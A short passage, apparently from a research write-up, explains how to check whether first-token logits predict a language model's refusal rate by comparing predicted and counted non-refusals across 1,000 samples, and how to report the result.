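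In the refusal experiment, the logits predict 47 and 269 non-refusals per 1,000 samples at temperature 1, with standard errors of about 7 and 14. If she counts 50 and 262, the first token was a good predictor of whether the whole answer was a refusal. If she counts 45 and 150, the sentence still makes refusal less likely, but many answers that don't open like a refusal must still end in one. She should then report the counts as the size of the effect on behaviour.
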